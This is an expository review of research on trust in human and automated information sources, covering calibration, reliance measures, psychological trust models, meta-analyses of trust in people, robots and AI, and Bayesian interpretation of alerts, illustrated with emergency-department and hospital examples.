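# Trust in human and machine information sources: the factors that shape it and how it can be matched to reliability when stakes are high

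## What trust, reliance and calibration mean and how they are measured

Most consequential decisions rest on information that the person deciding cannot check directly, whether it comes from colleagues, instruments, AI systems, or displays that combine several of these. Psychologists had scales for trust between people by the 1960s. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024), research on trust in machines followed in the early 1980s, when computer decision aids spread. Much of that research now concerns AI. Researchers want trust to match how reliable a source is, which can mean lowering trust as well as raising it.

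A doctor in an emergency department is treating a breathless patient. A colleague has examined the patient and thinks it is a mild chest infection that can be treated with tablets and rest at home. The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip, reads 86%, which is low enough to need oxygen and a hospital bed. But the patient's hands are cold, which can make the reading inaccurate. An AI program that reads chest X-rays marks a collapsed lung, with a stated confidence of 80%. A collapsed lung might need a chest drain within the hour, but the colleague looked at the same X-ray and saw no sign of one.

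The doctor's trust in a source, the doctor's reliance on it and the source's trustworthiness are three different things. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable, and most later work uses this definition. Reliance is acting on the source's information. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the source that would justify trust, above all its reliability on the task at hand. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, which is the person's own assessment of those qualities and can differ from the reality.

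Other writers have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the state of having put oneself at risk. Lee and See kept it as an attitude because, in their causal model, workload, time and self-confidence also affect whether a person acts on that attitude. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. The doctor may think little of the X-ray program and still order a second scan, because a missed collapsed lung can kill and a scan takes twenty minutes, so the order doesn't show that the doctor trusts the program.

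### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a source and what the source can do. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for tracking trust while people work with an AI system, writes the mismatch at time *t* as a subtraction:

Δₜ = Hₜ − Mₜ

Here Hₜ is an estimate of the person's trust and Mₜ is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. The person overtrusts the system if Δₜ is above a chosen threshold τ and undertrusts it if Δₜ is below −τ. Otherwise, their trust counts as calibrated. A designer sets τ lower where the risk is higher. If a doctor treats the X-ray program as right nine times in ten, but it is right seven times in ten, Δₜ is +0.2. The subtraction only makes sense if both quantities are on the same scale, and often they aren't. For example, nobody knows what accuracy corresponds to a 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire.

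Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be a poor guide in individual cases, which is why Lee and See paired calibration with resolution, or how finely trust distinguishes better from worse performance. Suppose a program reads 95% of sharp X-rays and 55% of blurred ones correctly, and half the X-rays are blurred. A doctor who gives every result a 75% chance of being right has perfect calibration overall but no resolution. That doctor will rely on the program too little for sharp images and too much for blurred ones.

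Specificity is how much a person's trust varies between a device's functions and between occasions. With high functional specificity, the doctor trusts the program more for broken ribs, which it detects well, than for small lung collapses, which it detects badly. With high temporal specificity, the doctor discounts the oximeter's reading while the patient's hands are cold and trusts it again ten minutes later, when a blanket has warmed them. With low specificity, the doctor trusts the whole device equally for every function and on every occasion.

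### Calibrated trust and calibrated confidence

The confidence a system displays, such as the X-ray program's 80%, is calibrated if the answers it marks 80% turn out right 80% of the time. This depends only on the system and its outputs. Calibrated trust is a property of the user, and either can exist without the other. A user may disbelieve accurate percentages, or may learn that the program's answers marked 80% are right only about 60% of the time and act accordingly.

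*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can make that second kind of correction. Over 50 trials with immediate feedback, 200 online participants judged whether an AI's answer was right. They were told the task involved counting coloured dots, but the counts were equal, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. In the last ten trials, the group shown a standard confidence signal judged correctly 86% of the time, the group shown an inflated signal 87%, and the group shown a deflated signal 88%. A fourth group saw a reversed signal, in which high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and judged correctly 69% of the time. In that group 44% of participants never really learned, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others.

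They described the mental correction with a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

where *c* is the confidence the system states, *v* the accuracy the person attributes to it, *b* the person's baseline trust and *w* their sensitivity to the stated figure. A person who takes the percentages at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. Participants began at about *b* = 0.60, which amounts to believing that an AI reporting 50% is right about 65% of the time. Those facing an overconfident system have to bring *b* down, and those facing the reversed signal have to turn *w* negative.

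The result is encouraging, but the task was relatively easy. The published parameters imply that an answer displayed at 60% confidence in the standard group was right about 96% of the time. Even that group therefore did not see strictly calibrated confidence, and a participant could do well by finding a confidence cut-off. The doctor in the emergency department has no such clean separation between right and wrong answers and may never learn whether the program was right.

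### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In 1997, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the terms misuse and disuse for the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when that reliance is not justified. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as operators in some paper mills did with automatic controllers. Researchers who study AI advice usually call the same errors overreliance (accepting wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting right advice), and use "appropriate reliance" for reliance that avoids both.

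Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking other available evidence. It overlaps with overreliance, but either can occur without the other. A doctor who accepts a program's diagnosis of a collapsed lung without listening to the patient's chest shows automation bias, even if the diagnosis is correct. A doctor who listens carefully, hears something ambiguous and then accepts the program's diagnosis has overrelied if it proves wrong, but has not shown automation bias. An experiment can't distinguish between these cases if it records only people's answers and not what they checked.

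### Questionnaires

The great majority of studies measure trust by asking people how much they trust the system. The most common questionnaire is the scale that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. It has twelve statements, seven about trust ("I am confident in the system") and five about distrust, each rated from 1 to 7. Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, so many researchers reverse the scores on the five distrust statements and average all twelve.

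Scharowski and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. They showed 1,485 people in the United States videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot behaving well or badly. On a common index of misfit, where values below .06 count as good, the one-scale model scored .157. A model with separate trust and distrust scored .103, which is still too high, though it met the thresholds on two other indices. The split may be partly an artefact, because the five distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, and wording alone can make items cluster. However, the two scores also related differently to mood, with positive feelings correlating .41 with trust and only −.17 with distrust. Reporting both scores takes no extra effort and avoids a single figure that could mean either mild indifference or active suspicion.

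Researchers also commonly reword the scale's items for AI and rarely test the reworded version. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* criticises many questionnaires for mixing questions about attitude with questions about intended behaviour. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) points out that occasional ratings miss changes in trust during a task.

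A more basic objection is that a single global score cannot measure calibration. As *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes, calibration is a relation between trust and performance, and a questionnaire measures only trust. The score also does not reliably predict behaviour. Some studies find a strong link between stated trust and behaviour, but *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists others where the two did not match, including one whose researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox" for the mismatch.

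### Behaviour and the body

Behavioural measures record what people do, such as how long they take to decide, how often they hand the task over and how often they accept advice. Two especially common measures are the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A value of 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it fully. Researchers can collect these measures unobtrusively during real work, without asking people to introspect. But *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that there may be nothing to record when a person doesn't interact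 with the system, and identical choices can come from different attitudes, as with the second scan.

Physiological signals could measure trust continuously without asking people questions. Researchers have tried skin conductance, heart rate, eye movements and several kinds of brain recording. Lower skin conductance tends to go with higher trust, according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, which links it to lower arousal and mental load. But arousal also rises with danger and workload, whatever a person thinks of the machine, so the signal is hardest to interpret when stakes are high. The equipment is also an obstacle outside the laboratory.

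### One hundred cases

A worked example shows what the common behavioural counts leave out. Suppose a person and an AI system judge the same 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the person gives a first answer before seeing the AI's. Both are right in 58 cases, only the person in 12, only the AI in 22, and neither in 8. The person's first answer is therefore right in 70 cases and the AI's in 80. With only two possible answers, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so they agree at first in 66 cases (58 right, 8 wrong) and disagree in 34.

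The person keeps their first answer wherever the two agree. They switch to the AI's answer in 15 of the 22 cases where only the AI is right. They also switch in 6 of the 12 cases where only they were right, which leaves 6 of those correct. In total, they get 58 + 15 + 6 = 79 cases right. Someone who always picked the right party in a disagreement would get 58 + 22 + 12 = 92.

The final agreement fraction is 87% (66 original agreements plus 21 switches), and the switch fraction is 62% (21 of 34). Both figures are identical in the first three rows below.

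| How the person decides | Switches when only the AI is right (of 22) | Switches when only the person is right (of 12) | Final agreement with the AI | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 15 | 6 | 87 | 79 |
| Switches almost always at the right time | 21 | 0 | 87 | 91 |
| Switches mostly at the wrong time | 9 | 12 | 87 | 67 |
| Always follows the AI | 22 | 12 | 100 | 80 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 0 | 66 | 70 |

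An agreement rate of 87% is therefore compatible with anywhere from 67 to 91 right answers. Yet *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers use such counts to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, as if they were the same.

A better pair of measures is based only on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, here 15 of 22 cases, or 68%. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong, here 6 of 12 cases, or 50%. Someone who always told right advice from wrong would score 100% on both.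 The scheme leaves out cases of initial agreement because no one can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same. The traditional count of overreliance includes them, so this person would be counted as following wrong advice in 14 of 20 cases, even though they had already made the same mistake in 8 of the 14.

These measures have limits. Someone who switched at random in 21 of the 34 disagreements would end with about 76 right, so most of the person's gain from 70 to 79 comes from the AI being better on average, and only about three cases come from choosing well. Even those three could be due to chance, because with so few disagreements, the difference between switching in 68% of the cases where it helped and 50% of those where it hurt is about one standard error. The definitions also judge reliance by outcome, so a person who sensibly follows a source that is right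 95% of the time is still counted as overrelying in the other 5% of cases. The maximum of 92 assumes hindsight, and nobody should expect a real user to reach it without some further clue about which answers are wrong.

### How seldom studies follow trust past an error

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched the literature from 2018 to 2025 and ended with 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They had already discarded studies that counted only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these are among the more careful ones. Ten of the 22 reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance; thirteen reported overreliance but only eight underreliance. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most took a fixed measurement of reliance on separate interactions, and the review names the change of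 reliance over time as a neglected subject. (The formulas for relative self-reliance and weight of advice in its appendix are misprinted.)

Recalibration, the adjustment of trust after a source has erred, gets even less attention in the studies reviewed by Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. Only one of the six studies, all of which examined AI advice under risk or conflicting information, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study stated trust fell modestly and reliance fell less. None of the six used a formal calibration analysis, which checks whether people's expectations tracked the system's measured performance. Six hand-picked studies cannot show how common such work is across the field, and Li and Steyvers show that calibration can be measured by comparing perceived with actual accuracy at each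 level of confidence, early and late in the task. Still, both reviews found the same gap, which is serious for anyone who has to keep working with a source after it has failed.

Different kinds of study provide different evidence about trust and reliance. Theory can define the terms and work out what a consistent person would do, but it cannot show that anyone does it. Laboratory experiments can establish causes because they change one thing at a time, though usually with volunteers who stand to lose a few cents. Simulations let researchers stage failures too rare or dangerous to wait for, but they build in the researchers' assumptions about how failures look. Studies of doctors, pilots or officers test people with real skill, mostly in small numbers and on cases without consequences. Field records cover decisions with real consequences but often lack the correct answer, so they show how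 often people overrode a system and seldom whether they should have. Accident investigations reconstruct a single decision in more detail than any other method, but they begin from a bad outcome, so they miss the many occasions when someone relied on the same source in the same way and nothing happened.

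## Psychological models of trust and the pooled evidence on their factors

Two nurses can use the same warning system for a month and trust it to very different degrees. Psychologists explain such differences with models that list what trust depends on and how those factors affect one another. Three are especially influential in research on people and machines. All three are stated in words rather than equations, so they predict whether trust will rise or fall but not by how much. Researchers have also combined the results of hundreds of studies, so we can check how strongly each listed factor correlates with trust.

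### Trust between people

In 1995, the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published the most widely used model of trust between people. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, even one you can't monitor or control. In their model, this willingness depends on how a person sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the other party's skill in a particular area. Benevolence is how far their motives align with those of the person trusting them, and integrity is how far they stick to principles that person accepts.

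The emergency doctor might think a colleague reads X-rays well but mainly wants to free up a bed. That is a doubt about benevolence, and a long record of correct diagnoses wouldn't remove it. If the doctor instead believes the colleague cares about the patient but never admits to being unsure, the doubt is about integrity.

The model also includes the trusting person's propensity to trust, a general readiness to trust others before knowing anything about them. The results of trusting someone then change how the person sees them, which affects whether the person trusts them next time.

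### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See adapted these ideas to machines. They replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose, respectively. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people use it as they intended.

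They sorted the bases of trust from 14 earlier studies, covering settings from close relationships to paper mills, under these headings. This shows that the headings are broad, but not that people think in these terms. Slightly more direct evidence comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators rated their trust on a separate scale for each heading. Changes in how well the plant ran affected the performance ratings most, while the presence of a fault affected the process ratings most.

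People can also reason from one kind of information to another. A nurse who understands how a monitor works can guess how it will perform on an unusual patient. Trust is therefore more robust when it has several bases. Someone who knows only that a device has been right so far has little reason to keep trusting it once it fails.

Lee and See describe three routes by which information turns into trust:

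- In the analytic route, a person weighs the evidence, for example by counting how often an alarm was right.
- In the analogical route, they judge by category, rule or reputation. An experiment that Lee and See cite found that false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this.
- In the affective route, they react emotionally when the machine meets or breaks an expectation.

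Lee and See consider the affective route the most powerful, because feelings change how people interpret evidence more than evidence changes feelings. They support this with studies of a gambling task. Healthy volunteers began to sweat slightly when considering risky choices, and to avoid them, before they could say which choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason normally but kept choosing badly. These studies show that emotion helps people choose between gambles. It is plausible that emotion also guides trust in machines, but the studies did not test this.

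The model also includes a feedback loop. Trust affects whether a person relies on the machine, and relying on it lets them see how it performs, which changes their trust. Someone who doesn't use it may get no new evidence, so their distrust can persist after the machine has improved. This matters less when people can judge the machine without relying on it. A nurse who ignores a warning can still find out later whether the patient got worse, but an operator who runs a pump by hand learns nothing about how the automatic controller would have run it.

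### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

*Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers published between January 2002 and June 2013. In every study, people used an automated system to achieve a goal. It sorted the influences on trust into three layers by their source.

Dispositional trust is a person's overall tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the surroundings and on aspects of the person that change with the context. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. This trust has an initial part, which *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes as trust before any interaction, and a dynamic part that forms during use.

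Hoff and Bashir's systematic review organised findings, so the layers in its model don't show which influences are strongest. The model is compatible with Lee and See's because it classifies the origins of a person's trust, while theirs classifies what people judge about a machine. A good record, for example, counts as learned trust in Hoff and Bashir's model and as performance in Lee and See's.

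### A nurse and a new warning system

Suppose a hospital installs a program that monitors patients' pulse, blood pressure and breathing, and warns a nurse when one is likely to deteriorate. The manufacturer has made it very sensitive so that it misses few patients, which means most warnings are false alarms. A friend on another ward has told the nurse that the program caught an internal bleed two hours early. In the first week it gives the nurse ten warnings, and two of those patients deteriorate. The nurse looks after four patients by day and eight at night.

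The models differ little before the first warning. The nurse has no direct evidence of the program's ability, so the nurse's propensity to trust matters a great deal in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model. In Lee and See's model, the friend's story and the hospital's account of what the program is for can produce high trust immediately. Hoff and Bashir would call this initial learned trust, which adds to the nurse's general disposition to trust.

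Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model predicts that after eight false alarms the nurse will think less of the program's ability and trust it less. In Lee and See's model, the size of the drop depends on whether anyone explained the false alarms. If the nurse knows that the designers accepted them in order to miss fewer patients, the alarms are consistent with the program's purpose and trust may barely change. Without that explanation, the alarms break an expectation and trust should drop sharply. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, the alarms lower dynamic learned trust, while the explanation would have shaped initial learned trust.

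The models differ more clearly in how they explain differences between day and night shifts. Hoff and Bashir include a situational layer, so the nurse's trust may itself change at night even though the program is the same. Lee and See place workload between trust and reliance, so a nurse with less time at night could act on more warnings without checking the patient first, while their opinion of the program stays the same. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model does little to explain such differences. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *How and why humans trust*, criticise it for this reason and add a set of contextual factors. A researcher could compare the explanations by asking nurses to rate the program on day and night shifts and recording how often they check patients before acting. If nurses check less at night but their ratings stay the same, that supports Lee and See's placement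 of workload.

A second nurse who starts out slightly more sceptical and dismisses warnings without going to the bedside will see fewer of the cases where a warning was right, so the feedback loop can make the two nurses' opinions diverge. Without the loop, one would expect their opinions to converge as evidence accumulated. Lee and See suggest that the loop may explain why people differ so much in their trust of the same machine.

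The case also shows why "trust in the program" may be too coarse a description. Suppose 5 of 100 patients will deteriorate, and the program flags 4 of them and 16 others. A warning is right 20% of the time (4 of 20), but a patient who isn't flagged is fine about 99% of the time (79 of 80). The nurse should therefore have modest trust in a warning and high trust in the absence of one. Lee and See discuss this distinction between acting on an alarm and relying on its absence. Their idea of functional specificity can accommodate it, but the other two models have no obvious place for it.

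### Pooled studies of trust between people

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. The largest one on trust between people, Hancock and colleagues' 2023 paper, covers 338 works published between 1974 and 2018. These provided 2,185 effect sizes, of which 2,125 were correlations and 60 came from experiments. In about 90% of the correlations, the outcome was how trustworthy someone considered another person, such as a teammate or a boss.

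Perceived trustworthiness had an average correlation of .34 with characteristics of the trusted person, slightly higher than its average correlations with the context (.28) and with characteristics of the person doing the trusting (.27). Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, and a correlation of .34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in perceived trustworthiness.

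Among characteristics of the trusted person, expertise correlated .41 with trust, reliability .32 and reputation .27. Some contextual factors correlated at least as strongly, including belonging to the same group (.57) and a shared understanding of the task (.42). Conflict within the team correlated −.25. The importance of a factor depended on who was trusting whom. A boss's expertise correlated .57 with their subordinates' trust, while a subordinate's expertise correlated −.02 with their boss's trust, although the second figure comes from only two samples.

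The correlations behind these averages vary widely. The 95% confidence interval for characteristics of the trusted person is narrow, from .33 to .36, but it shows only how precisely Hancock and colleagues estimated the average. They attribute about 6% of the variation between studies to sampling error. Their published variances imply that the true correlation has a standard deviation of about .26 across settings. It could therefore be around zero in one workplace and above .8 in another, so a hospital can't assume that the average applies to its own wards.

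The experiments also cast doubt on some of the larger correlations. Hancock and colleagues report experimental results as *d*, the difference in average trust between two groups, measured in standard deviations. Only two of the ten comparisons showed a reliable difference. People trusted those with a good reputation more than those with a poor one (*d* = 0.37), and those they were close to more than those they weren't (*d* = 0.22).

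Group membership had the largest correlation with trust (.57), but across 14 experimental samples its *d* was only 0.21, and the confidence interval just included zero. With two equal groups, a correlation of .57 corresponds to a *d* of about 1.4, almost seven times as large. Hancock and colleagues call the discrepancy surprising. One likely reason is that causation also runs the other way, since people who trust their colleagues come to feel part of the group. Another is that the same person often fills in both questionnaires, and someone in a good mood may give high ratings on each.

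Most definitions of trust make vulnerability central, yet risk had no reliable relationship with perceived trustworthiness in either the correlations (−.04, from three samples) or the experiments (*d* = 0.30, from four). These samples are too few to refute the definitions, but they show how rarely researchers have tested them. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, similarly finds that researchers studying trust in robots include vulnerability in their definitions but then give it little attention.

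### Pooled studies of trust in robots and AI

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, had much less evidence to pool. They found 29 relevant studies from 1996 to 2010. Ten papers provided 69 correlations, and eleven provided 47 experimental effects. Across all factors, the average correlation with trust was .26, and the average experimental effect was *d* = 0.71.

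| Group of factors | Average correlation with trust in people (2023) | Average correlation with trust in robots (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| The source | .34 | .24 |
| The context | .28 | .11 (interval includes zero) |
| The person doing the trusting | .27 | .09 (interval includes zero) |

Among the robot's characteristics, performance (such as reliability and failure rate) had an average correlation of .34 with trust, while attributes such as personality and human likeness had only a small one. Two military examples from Hancock and colleagues fit this pattern. A combat robot called SWORD reached Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. By contrast, a bomb disposal unit was so pleased with its robot's work that it named the robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it Purple Hearts.

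The table does not establish that the user has little effect on trust. With ten papers, an interval may include zero because there is too little data, and Hancock and colleagues warned that their estimates might change. The 2011 analysis also excluded studies of decision aids, because they differ from robots in mobility and in how they sense and act on the world. It therefore offers only indirect evidence about trust in programs that read X-rays or warn nurses.

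The group's update, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), found support for all three groups of factors and identified further predictors in each. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, a study of rehabilitation with robots and computers, the update again found that the robot's characteristics matter more than the user's, but some user factors, such as satisfaction with the interaction, were now significant. Satisfaction is an awkward example of a user factor because it probably depends on how well the robot worked.

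In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alexandra Kaplan and colleagues, from the same research group, pooled 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms without a physical form. Characteristics of the AI, the user and the context all predicted trust. The individual predictors included the AI's reliability and its human likeness, which may be unrelated to how well it performs.

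In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) examined the questionnaires behind such findings. They combined results from the better-tested scales and argue that researchers are converging on a common structure for trust in machines. However, they also show that researchers have been inconsistent, treating trust as an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a judgement, a willingness, a form of confidence or reliance itself. Many have written their own scales, often with little validation. A meta-analysis that averages correlations from such studies may therefore be combining measures of different things.

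### Personality and the disposition to trust

In all three models, some people can be more trusting than others from the outset. Scores on Julian Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale (1967), which measures this tendency, had a correlation of .56 when taken seven months apart. That is stable enough to indicate a lasting trait, though people's scores do change.

Disposition only weakly predicts whether someone will trust a particular person. In the 2023 meta-analysis, propensity to trust had a correlation of .22 with perceived trustworthiness, which accounts for about 5% of the differences. Unlike most results in that analysis, this one varied little more between studies than chance would produce. Hancock and colleagues had expected a stronger relationship because they read Mayer, Davis and Schoorman as treating propensity as perhaps the most important factor. They suggest that experience with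 a person soon overrides the initial inclination. This fits Lee and See's view that disposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous.

Lee and See cite studies in which people with a high propensity to trust were no easier to fool than others and were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. In a 1993 experiment by Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See think trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a machine's actual capability, but say this needs testing. A hospital should therefore be wary of using a personality test to pick out staff who will rely too much on a warning system.

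Initial trust can still affect later trust. Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in machines*, measured people's personality and their trust before and during a simulated drone surveillance mission, which some participants did on an ordinary computer and others in virtual reality. In both settings, personality predicted initial trust, and initial trust predicted later trust. Personality also had a significant effect on trust during the mission, but only for the ordinary computer. This suggests that personality may affect later trust partly through initial trust. The study can't show how long the influence would last over months of real use.

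### What correlations leave out about calibration

These averages don't measure whether people's trust was right. In the meta-analyses by Hancock's group, a positive effect means more trust, whether or not the source deserved it. A correlation between reliability and trust doesn't measure calibration either. Suppose staff on three wards each use four warning systems and estimate how often each system is right.

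| The system's actual accuracy | Ward A's estimate | Ward B's estimate | Ward C's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| 70% | 70% | 92% | 40% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 60% |

The correlation between accuracy and trust is 1 on every ward, but only Ward A is calibrated. Ward B overtrusts the systems by 18 percentage points on average and has poor resolution because it barely distinguishes the best from the worst. Ward C undertrusts all of them by 30 points. A correlation does not measure the overall level of trust or how steeply trust rises with accuracy, which calibration and resolution depend on.

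The opposite can also happen. If all four systems were right between 88% and 90% of the time, and staff gave estimates between 85% and 93% more or less at random, the correlation would be close to zero, but no estimate would be off by more than five points.

The ranking of source, person and context depends partly on how much each varied within the studies, because a factor that varies little tends to correlate weakly with trust. Experimenters can easily make a robot fail in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for another, while their participants may be students of similar age and education. The robot's performance will then seem more important than the users' characteristics, even if those characteristics matter a great deal in a hospital where staff range from new graduates to people with 30 years' experience.

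Hancock and colleagues suggested in 2011 that designers could reduce miscalibration by changing the robot. Their results show that a robot's characteristics can change trust, but whether a change brings trust closer to the robot's true reliability depends on how much people already trusted it. Making an unreliable robot seem friendlier, for example, could worsen calibration.

### Whether a machine can be benevolent

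Some researchers object that these models borrow ideas from human relationships that don't apply to machines. A warning program has no desires, so it can't be benevolent or have integrity in the sense of keeping to principles despite temptation. Lee and See acknowledge that machines have no intentions, while loyalty and shared values are central to trust between people. They also note that trust between people is usually mutual. A colleague knows whether you trust them and may behave better to keep that trust, but a program won't change its behaviour for that reason. Experiments that directly compare human and machine sources have found that people delegate to them differently.

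Another difference is the order in which trust develops. In an influential account of close relationships, people first find a partner predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in them. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* reports that the engineer Bonnie Muir tested this account with automation and found it valid, but cautions that factors identified in one field need not transfer to another. Lee and See describe a later study by Muir and Neville Moray that found the reverse, with faith mattering early and predictability later. The operators in that study had read a description of the machine's purpose before they saw it work. Lee and See conclude that trust develops from whatever information is available first rather than in fixed stages.

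One reply to the objection is that people treat machines socially even when they know they are machines, an idea psychologists call "computers are social actors". *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* uses this idea to argue that findings about trust between people are relevant to robots. It adds that trust in robots correlates strongly with trust in other automation, but that correlation compares two kinds of machine, so it can't show that trust in either resembles trust in a person. The social reactions are better evidence, but they only explain why a nurse might feel that a program is on their side, a feeling that can be mistaken.

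Lee and See's own reply is more useful for deciding what to trust. They argue that a machine has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. The nurse can reasonably ask why the manufacturer chose a particular alarm threshold and whether the hospital bought the program to help staff or to employ fewer of them. These questions concern people's benevolence, and the answers may help predict how the program will behave. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (2025) describes a distinction some researchers draw between performance-based trust, which concerns a robot's competence at a task, and relation-based trust, which means accepting it as a social agent. For a warning system, performance-based trust is the part that can be calibrated against a record of results.

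### Whether calibration is the right aim

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol object more broadly that researchers apply trust calibration to many decisions it doesn't suit. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching, and an AI tool correctly recommends the left path as shorter. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the tool was accurate, but we can learn little from this about whether the decision was good. Waiting, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker might all have been better.

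Their argument depends on decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the possible outcomes are known, and their probabilities are known or could be found out. In a large-world problem, some of the outcomes, or even the facts of the current situation, can't be known. Leonard Savage, the statistician who developed much of expected utility theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory to large worlds.

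Benk and Sokol think trust calibration rests on three assumptions that hold only in small worlds. The first is that there is a correct answer against which to judge the AI. The second is that the standard for judging it is stable, whereas an AI may change what the user wants during the conversation. The third is that the goals and options are fixed, so the user only has to decide whether to accept the AI's answer.

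They propose looking at three levels of a decision. The first is the choice itself, the second is how to make it, and the third is what the goals and options are. Ways of making a choice include following a rule, taking small steps and delegating to someone else, and trusting an AI is just one form of delegating. In their view, an AI could help at all three levels, but research on trust calibration mostly concerns whether people should accept its answer about the choice itself.

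Benk and Sokol argue that a better mathematical definition of calibration would not be enough. In 2024, Ziyang Guo and colleagues proposed one that compares people with an ideal decision-maker. Benk and Sokol say it works only once someone has specified the possible outcomes and how much each is worth, which is the difficult part of a large-world decision. They also admit that judging decisions by the quality of the process, as they propose, is hard because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success.

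The paper is persuasive about the limits of calibration, but it is conceptual, with an invented example and no data on whether people decide better with the help it recommends. Benk and Sokol also say that trust still matters and that calibration is valuable for well-defined problems, which many difficult decisions contain. Suppose the warning program indicates that a frail 90-year-old patient is about to deteriorate. The hospital can check whether the patient gets worse in the next twelve hours, so it can compare the nurse's trust in the warning with the program's record. But the program's record can't settle whether intensive care would be right for that patient, because that depends on what they want from the time they have left.

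## Mathematical models of source reliability, fused information and changing trust

The psychological models predict whether trust will rise or fall. A nurse deciding whether to act on a warning also needs a numerical estimate of how likely it is to be right. Models of an ideal receiver show what someone should conclude from sources of known reliability, whether or not people actually do. Models of changing trust are meant to predict the ratings people actually give, so researchers can test them.

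### What one alert is worth

Suppose a hospital program screens for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a ward where 2% of patients have it. The program alerts for 90% of the patients with sepsis (its hit rate) and for 10% of the others (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 patients, 20 have sepsis, and 18 of them trigger an alert. The other 980 trigger 98 alerts. Only 18 of the 116 alerts are correct, so a patient with an alert has about a 16% chance of having sepsis.

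Bayes' rule, the theorem behind this count, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Multiplying by it gives odds of 9 to 49, which is the same 16%. In an intensive care unit where 30% of patients have sepsis, the same alert would mean a 79% chance that the patient has it.

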